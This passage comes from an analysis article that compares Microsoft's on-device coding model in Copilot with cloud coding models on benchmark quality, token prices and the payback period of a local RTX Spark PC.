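Phi-4 also wrote a mostly accurate summary of five files in 16 seconds, while Qwen3 8B took about 13 minutes for the same task. But some local set-ups in Visual Studio Code could not reliably give the model the right project files, so the writer had to paste in code by hand. The article concludes that local models could take over summaries and first reviews but could not replace Copilot. Moving small questions to a local model wasn't worth it, since two short Copilot prompts used only 4 credits.

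The trial used modest hardware and models that were already old. Qwen3.6 and the first Gemma 4 models were available by then, though most of them would have been too large for an 8 GB card. The trial's most useful finding today may be that the software around the model caused as much trouble as the model itself.

In June, *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* (Migdał, 2026) reported on newer models and a better machine. Migdał called Qwen 3.6 27B the first local model that made sense as a general intelligence, and preferred this dense model to the faster, sparse 35B one. Running the 27B model made a MacBook uncomfortably hot to hold.

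*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) gives a more mixed account from a small software business. An expensive professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still didn't trust the local Qwen models to work unsupervised because they sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up. These faults were most common when Ellis compressed a model to fit a consumer card, which is a reason to watch for loops in Microsoft's 3-bit version too.

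Willison had a better experience with Ornith-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter coding model that takes up 20 GB at 4 bits. His initial impression was that it handled many tool requests in a row competently. Together with Morishige's August tests, these reports suggest that local models improved quickly during 2026. All are small, informal trials, and none includes the on-device version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

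### Aion, and what Apple and Google offer

Microsoft's Aion models also run locally, but they serve general Windows features and are not coding models. The instruction-following version has 2.3 billion parameters and an input limit of 32K tokens, according to *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026). It replaces an older model, Phi Silica, and Microsoft planned to offer it to Windows testers from late November and to everyone else by late January. Aion 1.0 Plan is its companion for planning tasks in Windows. Neither is an alternative for someone whose PC can't run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

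Apple has put a 20-billion-parameter model on Macs, but its developer guide advises against using it for code. Its design is still relevant to running large models on small machines. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) found that the expert weights stay in a 4.95 GB file in flash storage, and that the model selects experts about every 32 tokens. A model that selected new experts for every token would read from storage far more often. With this design, Apple's model and its safety models together used only 2 GiB of memory after a long request.

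Google's nearest equivalent to local models in Copilot is the local model support in its Antigravity SDK, a toolkit for building agents. *Introducing Support for Local AI Models in the Antigravity SDK* (Kotwani and Mullen, 2026) shows Gemma 4 26B working offline and recommends more than 24 GB of memory. In its hybrid demonstration, a cloud model planned repairs to three vulnerable files using only the file names and task descriptions. Local copies of Gemma then wrote and tested the fixes, so no source code left the machine. The local models processed 3,322 tokens and the cloud model 95, together less than half of what Microsoft's model uses on an average SWE-Bench Verified task. A planner that can't see the code would have a much harder time with a bug that hasn't been located.

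## Cloud coding models: quality and cost

In its October 7 update, Microsoft leaves tasks that "need more capability" to cloud models. The strongest cloud models solve clearly more tasks than the on-device version on the only benchmark with results for both, and the gap is probably wider in large codebases. The cheapest cloud models charge so little per token that a developer who bought a PC only to avoid those charges might need decades to recover its price.

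### Where the quality gap shows

The best comparison comes from Microsoft's own tests of MAI Code 2, the coding model it released on November 17. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the scores, which Microsoft measured in Copilot CLI with maximum reasoning.

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | On-device version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
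| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | – |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | – |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | – |

On Terminal-Bench, MAI Code 2 leads the on-device version by 18.3 points, or about 16 of the 89 tasks. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 leads the on-device version by 12.4 points, a little under two standard errors, so its lead is probably real but less certain. Part of each lead may come from the reasoning setting, because Microsoft trained its small model to be brief.

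Microsoft has published no score for the on-device version on the other three benchmarks, which include the harder work. The on-device version may well follow the same pattern as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, another small model. Qwen scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about 12 points behind MAI Code 2, but only 42.2% on DeepSWE 1.1, 31 points behind. The harnesses differ, so neither gap is exact. Still, a small model can score fairly close to a large one on short command-line jobs and fall far behind on difficult changes in a large codebase.

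Even the large models' scores differ noticeably on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov describes as a test of complex, repository-scale tasks. MAI Code 2 beats Opus 5.5 on two of the four benchmarks but trails it by 14.4 points on SWE-Atlas. A developer who chose by Terminal-Bench alone would pick MAI Code 2, which might do worse than Opus 5.5 on a bug that involves a dozen files.

Less evidence is available for the other leading models in Copilot. GPT-6 Astra's 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, not Microsoft's set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1, but GitHub's savings figures imply that Fable cost about 3.6 times as much, so the most expensive model isn't always the best choice for command-line work. Nobody appears to have published results for Google's Gemini 4 models under the same Copilot conditions.

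According to Millward, Microsoft says RTX Spark PCs bring "last year's frontier capabilities" to the desk. Those capabilities are enough to rename a function, write a missing test or summarize five files. The newest cloud models are more useful when the agent has to find the cause of a problem in unfamiliar code or work unsupervised for hours.

### MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash

Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the price.

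The quality percentages compare average scores over the four benchmarks: 63.2% for MAI Code 2, 64.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3% for Opus 5.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the average combines two benchmarks where MAI Code 2 scores higher than Opus with two where it scores lower. On SWE-Atlas, one of the latter, it reaches only 75% of the Opus score.

The price percentages depend on a temporary discount, as the headline of 송 (2026), in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2, 비용 40%에 GPT-6.1 Sol 성능 98%…할인가 기준*, points out. Aleinikov gives a promotional price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until May 17, 2027, after which both double. 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, reports Microsoft's average cost per task, which makes it possible to work out the effect:

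| Model | Cost per task | MAI Code 2's cost at the promotional price | MAI Code 2's cost at the standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | 41% of Sol's | 81% of Sol's |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | 5% of Opus's | 10% of Opus's |

MAI Code 2 remains much cheaper than Opus, but most of its price advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol disappears in May unless Microsoft extends the discount or OpenAI raises its price.

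Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much per token as MAI Code 2 at the promotional price, but its tasks cost 20 times as much, so it probably used about two and a half times as many tokens per task. Maximum reasoning tends to use more tokens, so running Opus at a lower setting would cost less, perhaps with little loss of quality on easy work.

MAI Code 2 Flash is the closer relative of the on-device version. It averaged 61.0% on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, according to 吴, against 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The average task cost $0.052, which Microsoft puts at 65% of Luna's cost and 20% of Haiku's. This price is also promotional. At double the price, Flash would cost 30% more per task than Luna but still less than half as much as Haiku.

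TrustList, a software directory, reports in *MAI Code 2* (2026) that Microsoft's tests did not use Copilot's helper agents. It also notes that Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the models for fundamental science research or very long agent work. Nobody outside Microsoft had confirmed the scores by mid-November, and Aleinikov reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had not yet listed MAI Code 2.

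In blind comparisons by 258 annotators, MAI Code 2's web interfaces won 64% of the votes against GPT-6.1 Sol's. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* also quotes a maker of automated-driving software that fine-tuned Flash on its history of fixes for an automotive coding standard. Flash then produced ready-to-merge fixes in 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework. That is impressive, but it covers only cases the frontier models got wrong, and the quotation doesn't include a figure for how often Flash failed where they had succeeded.

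Neither model seems to be available to run on a PC. GitHub mentions no downloadable version in its announcement, and Microsoft does not appear to have published their parameter counts, so there is no way to estimate whether either would fit in 128 GB. According to TrustList, Microsoft plans to offer both through OpenRouter, Vercel and several coding tools, but has given no dates. Aleinikov mentions a programme for large companies called MAI Licensed Weights, but it is unclear whether it covers these models. Even if it does, a licence for selected customers would not be a public download.

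Microsoft could still release a local version of MAI Code 2 Flash. It announced the on-device version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash eight weeks after the cloud version, and the same interval would put the new announcement in mid-January 2027. Microsoft hasn't promised one, but someone planning to spend $6,000 mainly to run the older model has a reason to wait a few weeks.

For now, the new Flash model competes directly with the on-device version for explanations, small edits and routine fixes. It is on every Copilot plan, including Free and Student, and needs no special hardware. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft as betting on affordable models for particular tasks instead of frontier performance for every job. Both a local model and a cloud model at five cents a task fit that approach well.

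### What Copilot charges

GitHub switched Copilot to usage-based billing on June 1, 2026, according to the blog vibecodehq. GitHub's *How model pricing works* explains the system. Input tokens, cached input tokens (earlier context that the service can reuse) and output tokens each have their own price. GitHub converts a request's total cost into AI credits worth one cent each. Every plan includes some credits, and GitHub charges for use beyond them. Code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types, cost no credits.

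These are some of GitHub's prices per million tokens from late November, with the increase for Gemini 4 Carbon that was due on December 1:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100K input | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, above 100K | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, cloud version | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
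| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |

(The OpenAI and Anthropic models also have a charge for storing new text in the cache, which is 25% above the input price. GitHub's list did not yet include MAI Code 2 or the GPT-6.2 models, although all of them were in Copilot by then.)

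The cloud version of Microsoft's model is cheap but no longer the cheapest. DataNorth's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash* lists the model's predecessor at $0.75 for input and $4.50 for output, so the August price was 73% lower, as GitHub advertised. That price was the same as for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6 Luna costs half as much for input and less than half as much for output.

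Haiku 5.5 has the same low price as Luna until a request passes 100,000 input tokens, when every rate rises fivefold. An agent that has read many files can easily pass that limit, which may be why Haiku's tasks cost about three times as much as Luna's in Microsoft's tests.

Individual questions cost very little. The Indiana Office of Technology, which publishes Copilot costs for state employees, assumes that a typical chat uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Such a chat costs $0.0016 with the cloud version, or more than 600 chats for a dollar. With Opus 5.5 it costs about $0.028.

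### What a suitable PC costs

The 128 GB version of the Surface Laptop Ultra costs $5,899.99, according to 智东西, and the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box starts at $5,999.

For someone who already planned to buy the $2,599 base laptop, the extra cost is about $3,300. Even that overstates the cost of running the model, because it includes the faster version of the RTX Spark chip, which also helps with video editing and games. A developer who already owns a suitable machine has no hardware cost to recover.

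### How long the PC takes to pay for itself

If an RTX Spark PC wrote at Microsoft's measured speed of 51.12 tokens per second all day and night:

51.12 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.42 million tokens

4.42 million tokens × $1.20 per million ≈ $5.30

A full day of non-stop writing would therefore cost $5.30 at the cloud version's price, so the Dev Box would take 1,132 days, or about three years, to pay for itself. At Opus 5.5's price, the same tokens would cost $88 and the machine would pay for itself in 68 days. At Fable 5.2's price, it would take 34 days.

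This calculation leaves out input, which makes up much of an agent's bill. The cloud service charges for the conversation every time the harness resends it, although most of it is cached. GitHub and Microsoft have not published typical figures, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose a task takes 30 turns, the context grows from 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, and the model writes 8,600 tokens, its average on SWE-Bench Verified. The turns add up to about 1.2 million input tokens, of which 60,000 are new and the rest cached. With the cloud version:

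| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 60,000 | $0.20 | $0.012 |
| Cached input | 1,140,000 | $0.02 | $0.023 |
| Output | 8,600 | $1.20 | $0.010 |
| Total | | | $0.045 |

Input accounts for more than three-quarters of the cost. The PC doesn't reread the cached part either, so it needs about 65 seconds to read the new text and 168 seconds to write, just under four minutes in all. Running nonstop, it could do about 370 of these tasks a day, which would cost nearly $17 in the cloud. That is three times the value of the output alone, and it shortens the payback for the Dev Box to about a year.

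Electricity adds little to the cost. If the whole machine draws 120 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a day of continuous work costs about 58 cents, and a single task costs less than a fifth of a cent.

Hours of use matter far more, because nobody has 370 small programming tasks a day. A busy developer might give an agent 20 on each of 230 working days, which would keep the PC's model busy for about 80 minutes a day. This is how long the hardware would take to pay for itself, assuming every cloud model used the same number of tokens:

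| Cloud model replaced | Cost per task | Cost per year | Dev Box | Extra cost of the 128 GB laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.023 | $107 | 60 years | 33 years |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.045 | $208 | 30 years | 16 years |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.35 | $1,610 | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.70 | $3,220 | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.17 | $5,391 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
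| GPT-6 Astra | $2.32 | $10,672 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

The fairest comparison is with the cloud version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which differs from the local model only in compression. A Dev Box costs as much as about 133,000 of these tasks in the cloud. Even a developer who kept the PC working eight hours every working day would need nearly five years to recover its cost.

The figures for the frontier models look much better, but they assume that the on-device version works equally well. If three tasks in ten still had to go to Opus 5.5, the payback period for the Dev Box would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 years, before counting the developer's time on the failed attempts. A cheap cloud model can also do most tasks that the PC does well. A developer who uses Opus for routine edits could save nearly as much by choosing Luna or MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from the menu, without buying hardware.

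Frontier models, however, can use far more tokens than this example assumes. At the $6.31 per task that Microsoft measured for Opus 5.5, fewer than a thousand tasks would cost as much as a Dev Box. But those were difficult benchmark tasks run at maximum reasoning, and the on-device version would probably fail many of them.

Copilot's billing reduces the savings further in two ways. A developer who stays within the plan's included credits saves nothing by moving work to the PC, because GitHub charges extra only for use beyond them. Some Copilot services, such as code review, also choose their own model. GitHub estimates that a code review at the Balanced level costs an average of $1.50, which would pay for 33 of the example tasks on the cloud version.

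Setting up the model also takes time. At $70 an hour, the three hours mniehaus spent on a graphics card would cost about as much as a year of the cloud version in this example.

### "Unmetered intelligence"

According to Millward, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows and devices at Microsoft, told the October 7 audience that Windows "unlocks unmetered intelligence". This is literally true of the on-device version, since the user pays only for a little electricity to process another thousand tokens.

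But the user has paid for the Dev Box in advance. Over three years, it costs $5.48 a day whether or not anyone uses it, slightly more than the $5.30 that a full day of non-stop output would cost from the cloud version. One PC can also write only about 4.4 million tokens a day at Microsoft's measured speed, while a cloud customer can run ten agents at once by paying for all ten.

"Unmetered" therefore describes how users are billed better than how much they spend. Herrera reports that local AI has become popular partly because it can be cheaper than the cloud. This model is cheaper mainly for people who already have the hardware or would otherwise send a lot of routine work to an expensive model.

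Cloud prices have been falling quickly. Microsoft cut the price of its small coding model by 73% in about two months. Anthropic charges 20% less for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, and OpenAI more than halved the output price of Luna between two generations. With each cut, a PC that someone has already bought takes longer to pay for itself. Individual prices can also rise, though. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double on December 1, and that of MAI Code 2 is due to double in May.

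### Benefits that the calculation leaves out

A fixed cost has some value even when it is higher, because a company knows what its PCs cost. A badly written instruction can make a cloud agent loop and use up a month's credits, while the same mistake on a PC wastes an afternoon of computing time. GitHub lets customers set a budget that stops further use, but this also stops the work.

When each attempt is free, developers may also have the model try the same fix five times and keep the best result, run it over every file in a project overnight, or test new instructions on a hundred old bugs. These uses are inexpensive in the cloud too, at 4.5 cents a task, but people often avoid small charges, especially if a manager sees the bill.

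The downloaded weights stay the same until the user replaces them. Cloud providers change and withdraw models on their own schedule, which can disrupt a process that a team has tested. A local copy keeps working through an outage or a price rise.

Cloud token prices don't matter to customers whose code can't go to a data centre, because they have no cloud bill to reduce. The useful comparison for them is between a $6,000 PC running this model and the same PC running Qwen3.8-27B or GLM-5.3-Flash.
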